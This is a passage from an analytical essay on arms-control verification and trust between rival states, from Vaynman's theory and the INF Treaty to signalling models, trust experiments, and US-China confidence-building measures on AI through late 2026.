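| 25 per cent | 3.75 | 4.5 | 3.5 | Lightly monitored agreement |
| 50 per cent | −2.5 | 0 | 1 | Intensively monitored agreement |
| 90 per cent | −12.5 | −7.2 | −3 | No agreement |

When Arden's doubt is 25 per cent, for instance, an agreement with reports is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 8 − 1, or 4.5. Arden starts to want reports as its doubt rises from 10 to 25 per cent. As its doubt falls from 90 to 50 per cent, a deal becomes worthwhile, but only with inspections. The example leaves out that inspections may deter a tempted rival as well as expose it, and that Borva has to agree to them.

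In Vaynman's account, domestic upheaval often moves governments towards the middle. A new leader may have different views about force, and mass protests may push a government to spend less on its army. Foreign observers usually can't tell whether a new leader will be better or worse than the last, but the theory only requires them to doubt that their old assessment still holds.

The theory partly supports Gray. When a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is strongly tempted to cheat falls from 90 per cent to 50 per cent, its uncertainty increases, but the rival also looks less dangerous. Agreements between enemies should therefore tend to follow some softening, as he observed. They don't require friendship, though, because a government at 50 per cent still thinks its rival is as likely as not to be strongly tempted to cheat. Hedging fits his argument much less well, because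 in those cases states sign formal agreements when a good relationship starts to look doubtful.

### Two centuries of upheaval

Vaynman first tested the theory in her 2014 doctoral dissertation, on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. The catalogue in her book starts in 1713 and lists the 225 or so agreements. The tests cover pairs of states, including pairs that signed nothing, because a list of agreements alone couldn't show whether upheaval makes agreement more likely.

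She measures upheaval by changes of leader or large changes in the cabinet, and by public unrest, using existing data on demonstrations, riots and general strikes. She sorts agreements by how much each side can find out about the other. The low category covers reports and notifications that a state supplies itself, and the high category covers more intrusive methods such as on-site inspections. One set of statistical models estimates whether a pair signs an agreement, and another estimates which kind it signs.

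After controlling for other influences on arms control, Vaynman found that both leadership change and unrest made an agreement more likely. The effect on monitoring also depended on the earlier relationship, as the theory predicts. Because agreements are so rare, the practical importance of these findings depends on the size of the effects. If two rivals had a 1 per cent chance of signing an agreement in an ordinary year, an upheaval that doubled the chance would raise it to only 2 per cent.

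The effect of uncertainty about a new leader also can't easily be separated in the data from the effect of a real change in what the leadership wants. A new leader who wants a deal makes one more likely whether or not foreigners are unsure about him. To tell the two apart, a historian has to look at what officials believed at the time.

Vaynman's case studies cover several agreements. In February 1999, after a modest thaw, India and Pakistan, both under fairly new leaders, signed the Lahore Declaration and agreed to notify each other of missile tests. She treats this as hedging, but the nuclear tests both countries had carried out the year before are a simpler explanation. Within months of signing, they were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir. Egypt and Israel took a greater risk with their 1979 peace treaty, which followed food riots in Egypt and the election of a new Israeli government, and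 came six years after a major war between them. The treaty included demilitarised zones with outside observers.

### How the INF Treaty came about

The INF Treaty is Vaynman's most detailed case. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could hit Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to respond with American Pershing II and cruise missiles. In November 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up such missiles. Perkovich reports that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who persuaded Reagan to make the proposal, was partly trying to win support in Congress for new weapons.

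The first round of talks failed. In 1982 the American negotiator Paul Nitze and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but neither government accepted it. The Soviet delegation walked out when the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983 and returned in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Reagan expected little from Gorbachev and described him in a memorandum as "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals".

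Over the next two years Gorbachev made most of the concessions. In 1986 he accepted the inspections in the Stockholm Document, against the wishes of the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. The chief of the General Staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason. That October, at Reykjavik, Gorbachev and Reagan came close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons, but they couldn't agree on Reagan's planned missile shield. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on the shield as a condition of a deal on medium-range missiles. In June he accepted inspections at the sites that made and stored these missiles, and in July he proposed eliminating them worldwide, along with a class of shorter-range ones.

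On 10 September 1987, Reagan's senior advisers met in his Miami hotel room to settle how much verification to demand. Vaynman draws on interviews with two participants to show that the advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. In Moscow, a memorandum from December 1986 had noted Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's losses in Congress. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders wondered whether these troubles had made Washington more serious about a deal. She acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce, and the evidence of useful doubt is much better on the American side.

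Mclean (1992) points out in *Tainted Victory* that the treaty eliminated the missiles just as the United States had proposed in 1981. The same basic offer failed in one round and succeeded in the next, so its terms can't explain the difference. Gorbachev's arrival can explain it, as Vaynman argues, but the Soviet economy had also worsened, and American missiles that were only planned in 1981 were now in Europe.

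Wheeler and colleagues attribute the change to Gorbachev's growing trust, after meeting Reagan at Geneva in 1985 and again at Reykjavik, that Reagan would not exploit his concessions. Washington gave him little in return, but it didn't take advantage of him. A State Department lawyer later said the administration had followed three rules: not to try to undermine the Soviet system, not to stop arms talks over other disputes, and not to gloat in public. In their account, economic weakness made concessions easier for Gorbachev to defend at home, but his main competitors for the leadership would probably have chosen confrontation.

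Some of this evidence comes from memoirs, which can be unreliable. Gorbachev later called his April 1987 meeting with the American secretary of state, George Shultz, a "milestone", but at the time he told the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new, and in the meeting he accused the Americans of "extortion". He also had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so he could take considerable risks without trusting Reagan much. Wheeler and colleagues' account is still compatible with Vaynman's. Gorbachev's growing confidence that Washington would not exploit him may have helped him accept inspectors, while American doubts about him made Washington insist on them.

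### Inspection, destruction and collapse

Reason's *Trust But Verify*, written while the treaty was before the Senate, objected that mobile missiles are extremely hard to find, so reductions are hard to confirm. A complete ban eased this problem because any missile an analyst sees is a violation, whereas under a limit of 100 the analyst also has to know how many others exist. A ban also prevents the owner of a hidden missile from openly testing it or training crews with it.

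Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force the following June. It provided for several kinds of inspection:

- Inspectors first visited the declared sites to check each side's figures.
- They watched the destruction of the missiles and confirmed that sites had closed.
- Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five.
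- Up to 30 resident monitors watched the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah.

Votkinsk mattered because it still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Without monitors, the Soviet Union might have shipped SS-20s disguised as SS-25s.

The inspections could have gone further. Washington, which publicly distrusted Soviet compliance, had earlier demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere. But in August 1987, when Moscow was willing to accept intrusive checks, Washington scaled back its proposal because American officials didn't trust Soviet inspectors with access to sensitive military and industrial sites.

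By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. This is hard to dismiss, because the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States before the Cold War rivalry had entirely ended. Gray could answer that relations had already improved a great deal by the time of the signing, which is true, but three months earlier American officials in Miami were still debating whether the Soviet leaders were sincere.

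The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August.

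American intelligence had detected the violation without inspectors, so undetected cheating did not cause the treaty to fail. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have concluded that the military balance had shifted against it since 1987, which would have given it a reason to cheat or leave. If so, the two sides no longer shared the interest that had led to the treaty, and more inspections would probably not have restored it.

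### What upheaval can't explain

The INF case also exposes a difficulty in Vaynman's theory. The Soviet Union had two other new leaders in the years before Gorbachev, Yuri Andropov in 1982 and Konstantin Chernenko in 1984. The theory implies that each change should have made Washington less sure of its assumptions and more willing to risk a deal. Instead, the talks collapsed under Andropov and did not resume until after Chernenko's death. This is probably because Gorbachev brought in new people and new ideas, whereas his predecessors looked like more of the same. If so, what observers learn about a new leader matters, as well as the fact that he is new.

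Upheaval can also make a deal harder to keep. In 2009, after mass protests over a disputed election, Iran tentatively agreed to send much of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. President Ahmadinejad's domestic opponents attacked the arrangement, and Iran backed away. A weakened government may look more open to compromise but be less able to deliver it. It may also fear inspectors more if it thinks foreign powers want to overthrow it. The theory explains why an uncertain rival would demand intensive monitoring, but not why the other state would accept it.

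It also explains little about how long agreements last. The political changes that brought Gorbachev to power could not guarantee that a Russian government would still want the INF Treaty thirty years later.

The dispute with Gray therefore remains partly open. Vaynman assumes without trying to prove that rivals can gain from mutual restraint, and asks when they will use a formal agreement to get it. A government could accept her theory, offer talks with intensive monitoring after an upheaval in a rival state, and still find that the rival would rather have the weapons.

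## Whether either approach builds trust

Vaynman explains when rivals sign an agreement, but not what they believe about each other after keeping it for ten years. The name "confidence-building measure" implies that carrying out such measures builds trust, and supporters of inspections often hope that inspections will too. If they are right, a modest agreement makes a bigger one easier to reach later.

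*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes three gaps in what a state knows about an adversary. Mistrust is uncertainty about the adversary's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is an imperfect view of its actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary has seen, or how much it trusts the state in return. Hotlines and notices mostly deal with misperception and misunderstanding. Johnson's 1967 message about the carrier aircraft, for example, gave Kosygin little evidence of what Washington wanted in the Middle East. Because trust depends on a rival's preferences, a hotline could clear up every false alarm without increasing trust.

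### What a clean result reveals

Suppose Arden initially sees a 40 per cent chance that Borva is willing to restrain itself, meaning that it would hold back even if it could cheat unseen. Out of 1,000 possible Borvas, 400 would be willing and 600 would not. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Among willing rivals, 95 per cent use the hotline routinely, as do 90 per cent of unwilling ones, since a false alarm is bad for both. That makes 380 willing and 540 unwilling rivals who use it, or 920 in all. When Arden sees Borva using the line normally, its belief that Borva is willing rises to 380 ÷ 920, or about 41 per cent.

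Inspections better separate willing rivals from unwilling ones. Suppose 98 per cent of willing rivals get a clean result, and the rest fail because of record-keeping errors. Every unwilling rival cheats, and inspectors miss 30 per cent of them. Clean results then come from 392 willing rivals and 180 unwilling ones, so Arden's belief that its rival is willing rises to 392 ÷ 572, or about 69 per cent.

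But a government that expects inspectors may decide not to cheat. If inspection deters 80 per cent of the unwilling governments, 480 of them comply, and about 470 of those get a clean result. Another 36 cheat without being caught. A clean result now raises Arden's belief only to 392 ÷ 898, or about 44 per cent.

| What Arden sees | Belief that Borva is willing | Belief that Borva is complying |
|---|---|---|
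| Routine hotline use, with no inspections | 41 per cent | 41 per cent |
| Clean inspection that deters nobody | 69 per cent | 69 per cent |
| Clean inspection that deters 80 per cent of the unwilling | 44 per cent | 96 per cent |

In the bottom row, effective verification makes Arden almost sure that Borva is complying. This confidence is above both thresholds in the Stag Hunt example, so Arden can hold back even if a betrayal would be catastrophic. But Arden learns little about Borva's motives and still thinks Borva is probably unwilling.

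Bad news is much more informative than good news. If the inspectors find a problem in the last case, Arden's belief that Borva is willing falls from 40 per cent to about 8. Silence on the hotline would lower it to 25 per cent. Repeated calls add little. Arden would need 22 routine calls to learn as much as from one clean inspection that deters nobody, and then only if each call were an independent test. A rival that finds the line useful will use it every time, so Arden would learn almost nothing from the hundredth call.

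### Signals that carry a risk

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd develops a theory of how states can build trust. He concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. A gesture is then convincing because an untrustworthy state would not have made it.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, lay out a version of his model in which two states meet twice and neither knows which type the other is. They use these payoffs:

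| Outcome for a state | Willing state | Unwilling state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The first meeting can be more or less important than the second. Let s be the stakes of the first meeting relative to the second, and t the chance that the other state is willing. Suppose each state treats cooperation in the first meeting as proof of good faith, and refuses to cooperate in the second with a state that did not cooperate in the first.

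An unwilling state that cooperates in the first meeting to look willing gives up s whatever the other state does. If the other state is willing, the unwilling one can exploit it in the second meeting, a gain worth 2t on average. Faking therefore brings no net gain once s is at least 2t. A willing state that cooperates in the first meeting gains s if the other also cooperates and loses s if it doesn't. When t is below one-half, this is an average loss of s(1 − 2t), which is worth accepting if it is no more than 2t, the value of a cooperative second meeting.

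| Trust at the start (t) | Smallest first step an unwilling state won't fake | Largest first step a willing state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 0.8 | 4 |
| 20 per cent | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 10 per cent | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Some first step always works, however low the trust. Kydd stresses this result because it contradicts offensive realists, who hold that states can never learn enough about each other to stop assuming the worst. But the range of steps that work becomes very narrow as trust falls. When trust is at 10 per cent, a government has to find a step worth between a fifth and a quarter of what comes later, and no one can measure the value of a missile cut or a troop withdrawal that precisely.

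Routine hotline use reveals little about a state's intentions, because even a state unwilling to show restraint gives up almost nothing by answering the telephone. Inspections backed by punishment remove the temptation that a willing state could have been seen to resist. Haynes and Yoder (2024), in *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity*, find the same difficulty with tit-for-tat policies. A state that reliably answers cooperation with cooperation gives hostile rivals a strong reason to behave well, so their good behaviour is weaker evidence of what they want. A state learns more from a less reciprocal policy, but forgoes the short-term cooperation of hostile rivals.

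Arden may learn more from Borva's decision to let inspectors in than from anything the inspectors find. If 60 per cent of willing rivals would accept intrusive inspections and only 20 per cent of unwilling ones would, acceptance alone would raise Arden's belief that Borva is willing from 40 to 67 per cent. Refusal is harder to interpret because a state may have other reasons for it. Iraq, for example, kept inspectors out to protect Saddam rather than any weapons.

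A state can also take a risk without an agreement. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack the West would have badly needed those divisions.

### Control and contracts in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. The computer paired them at random, assigned each person a type, willing or unwilling, and told them only whether the chance that their partner was willing was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. Each pair played two rounds, and participants guessed their partner's type between rounds. They could earn up to a dollar in the second round.

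Riskier signals were more reliable evidence that a player was willing to cooperate. Willing players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85 per cent when it was worth twice the second. Pairs of willing players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's theory predicts.

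Players still cooperated much less than the model predicted. Under most conditions, it predicted that every pair of willing players would cooperate, but the actual rate peaked at just over 40 per cent, or 54 per cent among those who started with high trust. Among pairs with low initial trust, 60 to 80 per cent failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Many players were too pessimistic about their partners. Willing players who defected when cooperation would have been better for them guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for those who cooperated. This gives some support to offensive realism as a description of how certain people think, but not as the rational policy its supporters take it to be.

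Other experiments suggest that checking on people can damage their goodwill. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) describes a game in which one player has 120 points and chooses how many to give to a second player, who starts with none and receives double the amount given. The second player can first impose a minimum gift. Most givers responded to control by giving less. When the minimum was 5 points, they gave about 12 on average, compared with 25 when the second player chose not to impose it. When the minimum was 20, they gave about 25 with control and 27 without. Control did the most harm when it was weak, perhaps because it conveyed suspicion without forcing anyone to give much. Most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust.

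Later experiments have reproduced the effect, but not its size. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 people. They again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to make control clearly counterproductive.

*Doing Away with Lawyers*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes a game Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan used to study what happens when a binding contract is removed. The first player receives $8 and can keep it or pass it to the second player, which triples it to $24. The second player can then split the money equally or keep $20. Some first players heard that their partner had chosen a binding contract, then, after two rounds, that the partner had rejected it. Among these players, the share who passed on the money fell from 100 per cent to about 40 per cent. Among first players who never had a contract, about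 86 per cent passed it on at the start, and the rate did not fall in the third round.

Malhotra and Murnighan conclude that people had credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour, so two rounds of cooperation had taught them nothing about the partner. This is another form of the 44 per cent problem. But trust also dropped because a partner who accepts a contract and then refuses to renew it looks suspicious. Similarly, Russia's refusal to readmit New START inspectors in 2022 gave American officials reason to worry, whether or not earlier inspections had crowded out their trust.

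Newer evidence points the other way. Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, set up small labour markets, each with seven employers and ten workers who traded for fifteen rounds. Employers offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, but workers could always shirk. Before the start, some employers saw results from a real past session in which workers had repaid good wages with hard work. Others saw a session in which they hadn't. The rules then came in three strengths:

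- Under weak enforcement, employers could break their wage promises and nobody could recognise a past partner. Initial trust made no difference.
- Under medium enforcement, employers had to pay the promised wage. Trusting employers offered more at first, then lost money on it and slowly stopped.
- Under strong enforcement, wages were binding and employers could also recognise workers they had hired before. Trusting employers paid well, kept the workers who responded and dropped the rest. Trust now made a large and lasting difference.

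Distrustful employers under the same strong rules never tried paying well, so they never discovered which workers were reliable. They gained little or nothing from stronger enforcement. Enforcement was strong enough to substitute for trust only in a fourth version, where every employer could see every worker's record.

These results are compatible with those of Malhotra and Murnighan, whose contract covered the whole exchange and so left a partner no chance to show good faith. Bartling and colleagues' rules constrained the employer's wage but not the worker's effort, which revealed the worker's character. States might similarly learn more about a rival from what a treaty leaves unregulated. Russia's apparent restraint after it suspended New START in 2023 was probably better evidence of its intentions than its earlier restraint under inspection, though the United States was still monitoring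 it by satellite.

These experiments differ greatly from foreign policy. Yoder and Haynes discuss an earlier experiment in which students and military officers chose differently, and they allow that experienced officials might behave more as the model predicts. Governments also decide through agencies that disagree with each other, and their mistakes have far more serious consequences than losing a dollar. The results on control are probably the hardest to apply to states. In Kosfeld and Falk's game, one player imposes a check on the other, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated inspections that applied to both. Unequal checks do cause resentment between states. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors, because countries without nuclear weapons objected to accepting inspections that the nuclear powers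 escaped. If states resent being singled out rather than being inspected, reciprocal inspection should do much less harm than the laboratory results suggest.

### From Helsinki to Stockholm

Europe ran the longest test of whether confidence-building measures build confidence. Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975, promising to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. Inviting observers was optional, and the Soviet Union's promise covered only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders.

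Relations got much worse over the following decade, which suggests that such notices did not build trust. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and in September 1981, during the crisis over the Solidarity movement in Poland, the Soviet Union held a huge military exercise called Zapad-81. Its notice of the exercise left out required details, including the number of troops, and Washington later called this a violation. Relations might have been even worse without the notices, but it is hard to find a decision in those years that the notices changed.

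The follow-up conference opened in Stockholm in January 1984, weeks after the Soviet delegation had walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles. For more than two years Moscow rejected on-site inspection as spying. Then Gorbachev overruled his military, and on 29 August 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, came to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept on-site inspection. The delegations finished the document in September.

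So the political change in Moscow came before the inspections. The dates don't support very well the idea that the inspections then helped bring about the INF Treaty by showing Soviet officers that they could live with foreign visitors. Gorbachev accepted inspections for medium-range missiles in June 1987, before American officers carried out the first Stockholm inspection, of an exercise near Minsk, at the end of August. A smooth visit may still have calmed some generals.

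Helsinki may have contributed to the thaw through the Final Act's promises on human rights, which dissidents in Moscow, Prague and Warsaw used to hold their governments to account. If that pressure helped to change Soviet politics, the credit belongs to those promises rather than to the rules on notice of troop movements. The notice rules did give diplomats ten years of experience with thresholds and forms, which let them write a stricter agreement quickly once Moscow was ready.

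### Seismologists and bomb designers

Rivals sometimes cooperate on technical matters before their relations improve. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives an example from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Each government benefited if the other's weapons were harder to misuse, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

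The Group of Scientific Experts is a longer-running example. The disarmament conference in Geneva set it up in 1976, on a Swedish proposal, to work out how countries could pool seismic recordings to detect nuclear tests. Scientists from both blocs kept meeting after the test-ban negotiations lapsed in 1980 and through the worst East-West tensions of the decade. In late 1984 they ran their first worldwide trial, in which stations exchanged basic measurements such as the arrival time and size of each signal.

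Politics still limited what the scientists could do. The Soviet Union resisted the regular exchange of full recordings, which are much more useful for telling an explosion from an earthquake, until 1986, under Gorbachev. Larger trials followed in 1991 and 1995. Negotiators therefore had a tested monitoring system to draw on when they wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996.

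Ten years of this cooperation did not ease Cold War tensions, but because of the group's work, governments did not need another decade of research when they wanted a treaty. Daley takes this as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but warns that the work was slow and depended on existing arms-control institutions.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a more secret activity, underground nuclear testing. A 1974 treaty had limited these tests to 150 kilotons, but neither country had ratified it, and the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. The two sides also disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Soviets preferred seismographs, while the Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole next to the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortened would indicate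 the size of the explosion.

The two countries tried both methods at both test sites. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. The results gave seismologists an explosion of known size at the main Soviet site. The results also fitted what many seismologists had already argued, that the hard rock there carries shock waves unusually well, so a permitted test could appear to exceed the limit when measured from a distance. Some of the American suspicion had probably come from a measurement error.

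This is the best example of a technical exercise that could reasonably raise trust. It did so by correcting a misperception based on false evidence of cheating, without revealing anything new about Soviet aims. In 1990 the two countries agreed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and brought it into force. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control, and the order of events supports that claim for this treaty. The experiment can't have started the thaw, since Reagan and Gorbachev had signed the INF Treaty eight months before the Nevada test.

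American and Soviet weapon designers also met through the experiment, many for the first time. Some of them worked together again after 1991 to secure nuclear material in a collapsing Russian state, and the trust between them proved useful to their governments.

### Trust between leaders

Nicholas Wheeler, whose work with colleagues on Gorbachev's confidence in Reagan bears on the INF Treaty, makes the general case for personal trust in *Trusting Enemies* (2018). He argues that leaders usually interpret a rival's signals according to what they already believe about the rival. A leader who is certain that the rival is hostile will see a concession as a trick, even if it requires a real sacrifice. Meeting face to face can create a bond in which each leader sees the other as a person with fears of his own, and they then start to treat each other's concessions as evidence of good intentions.

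Wheeler is describing where the 95s and 90s in the earlier example come from. Kydd's theory assumes that both sides know how likely an unwilling state would be to make a given gesture. In practice, leaders have to guess, and a conversation may change their guess. When Reagan and Gorbachev first met, in Geneva in November 1985, they left their advisers and talked with only interpreters present. Gorbachev's biggest concessions came later, which fits Wheeler's account. But he had already stopped Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally in August 1985, before they met, so some of his willingness to take risks did not come from meeting Reagan.

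Personal impressions can also be badly wrong. Neville Chamberlain came back from his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word. A leader may also mean what he says without controlling the people who must carry it out. When India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, rode a bus to Lahore in February 1999 to meet Nawaz Sharif, Pakistani soldiers were already moving into positions above Kargil. Sharif later said his army had not told him, which his army chief denied, but in either case Vajpayee's confidence in Sharif did not protect India.

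Trust of this kind is also lost when the leader who holds it leaves office. Reagan had come to regard Gorbachev as a partner, but when George H. W. Bush became president in January 1989, he promptly ordered a review of US policy toward the Soviet Union that delayed arms talks for months. Several of his advisers suspected that Gorbachev's reforms were meant to lull the West. The American monitors at Votkinsk kept checking missiles throughout the review because their access depended on a treaty, not on Bush's opinion of Gorbachev.

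## Confidence-building measures for AI

On AI, the United States and China have so far agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. These are all confidence-building measures, and researchers had proposed versions of them years before. The two countries have nothing for AI like the monitors at Votkinsk.

### The early proposals

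Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew up one of the first detailed lists of confidence-building measures for AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown and worried more about accidents. A military that fears falling behind may cut its testing short and field a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions. Rare events such as a nuclear attack leave very little data for training a machine to recognise them. A drone in disputed waters can't interpret a broad order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" the way an officer can. The drone will do whatever its software prescribes, even if its commander would have wanted something else.

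Horowitz and Scharre's most ambitious proposal is an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on INCSEA, to make drones and crewless ships behave predictably near a rival's forces. States could also mark these vehicles to show how autonomous they are, and keep them out of sensitive areas. If militaries were more open about how they test AI, rivals would have less reason to think they must rush. For nuclear weapons, they proposed strict human control over launch decisions and a ban on crewless vehicles that launch nuclear weapons. The ban would limit what a state may possess, so it is a small arms limitation measure rather than a confidence-building one.

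Two years later, attention had moved from drones to chatbots. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the measures that participants chose. The two lists together cover communication, rules of conduct and information sharing.

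| Kind | Measure | Source | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Crisis hotline | Shoker and colleagues | Let officials explain a malfunction before the rival reacts |
| Communication | Table-top exercises | Shoker and colleagues | Let officials rehearse an AI crisis on paper |
| Rules of conduct | Autonomous incidents agreement | CNAS | Make encounters with crewless vehicles more predictable |
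| Rules of conduct | Markings and off-limits areas | CNAS | Show what is autonomous and keep it away from flashpoints |
| Rules of conduct | Human control of nuclear launches | CNAS | Stop a software error from starting a nuclear war |
| Information sharing | Incident sharing | Shoker and colleagues | Let others learn from a failure before they repeat it |
| Information sharing | System cards | Shoker and colleagues | Publish a model's abilities, limits and test results |
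| Information sharing | Shared tests and joint red teaming | Shoker and colleagues | Find dangerous behaviour by attacking a model on purpose |
| Information sharing | Watermarks and provenance records | Shoker and colleagues | Help a government recognise a faked video or order |

Shoker and colleagues argue that CBMs suit AI because the technology changes quickly. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a treaty written around today's models could soon fail to cover the models that matter. A voluntary measure can start small and grow more specific, though they acknowledge that it is also easier to discard. They add that the United Nations talks on conventional weapons deal only with what states have identified as weapons, which leaves out most uses of a chatbot.

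They also argue that rivals can share safety research while keeping performance research private, since the two are largely separate. This works for some research, such as methods of marking AI-made images. It works less well for tests of dangerous abilities, because a result showing that a model can break into a power company's network is a safety finding that also describes a weapon. The trade-off between transparency and security remains, though it is milder here than for inspections.

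In 2024, UNIDIR published a study by Ioana Puscas on how states could develop CBMs for military AI together. A multilateral process can include countries that will buy military AI rather than develop it. But most of the incidents that worry the United States and China involve models that one of them built, and the two could agree on a procedure between themselves much faster.

### What governments adopted before 2026

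The first measures governments adopted were statements of principle. In February 2023 the United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which asks states to test their systems properly and train the people who use them. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China has not. American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither government offered the other a way to check that this was being done. Their statement is close to what Horowitz and Scharre had proposed.

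Companies have gone further than governments in sharing information. The leading American developers now publish system cards for most major models, and China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Both practices mainly serve domestic customers and regulators. A rival's intelligence service can also read system cards, but developers usually omit the details that would interest it most.

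### Two texts from one summit

On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York for trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams also discussed AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 26 September both governments published what the leaders had agreed.

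The American text is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government issued its own statement the same day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
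| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Second measure | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese government kept writing "AI", as did *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The difference is probably only branding, but it could cause trouble if an official argued that a fault in an ordinary chatbot was not a "super intelligence" incident and so did not need to be reported.

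More importantly, neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the kind of notice each side would give the other was also unclear. The leaders separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military AI accident could plausibly fall under either arrangement.

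Washington also made clear that it wanted the dialogue to stay limited. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. China took part in the talks even though, earlier in September, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output.

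### What happened in November

Bessent described his plans for the next meeting on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies.

The next day Bessent announced one result. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in two ways. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and in the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would cover a drone's choice of target, but the second might not. Even the narrower version goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent was speaking in a television interview, and a signed text would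 be much better evidence of what Xi accepted.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself held its November session. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin on what the two governments should discuss next, still described the session as set for that month. Bessent's reported remarks after Shenzhen covered human involvement, chips and trade, but no decision on how the incident channel would work.

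### An alert, step by step

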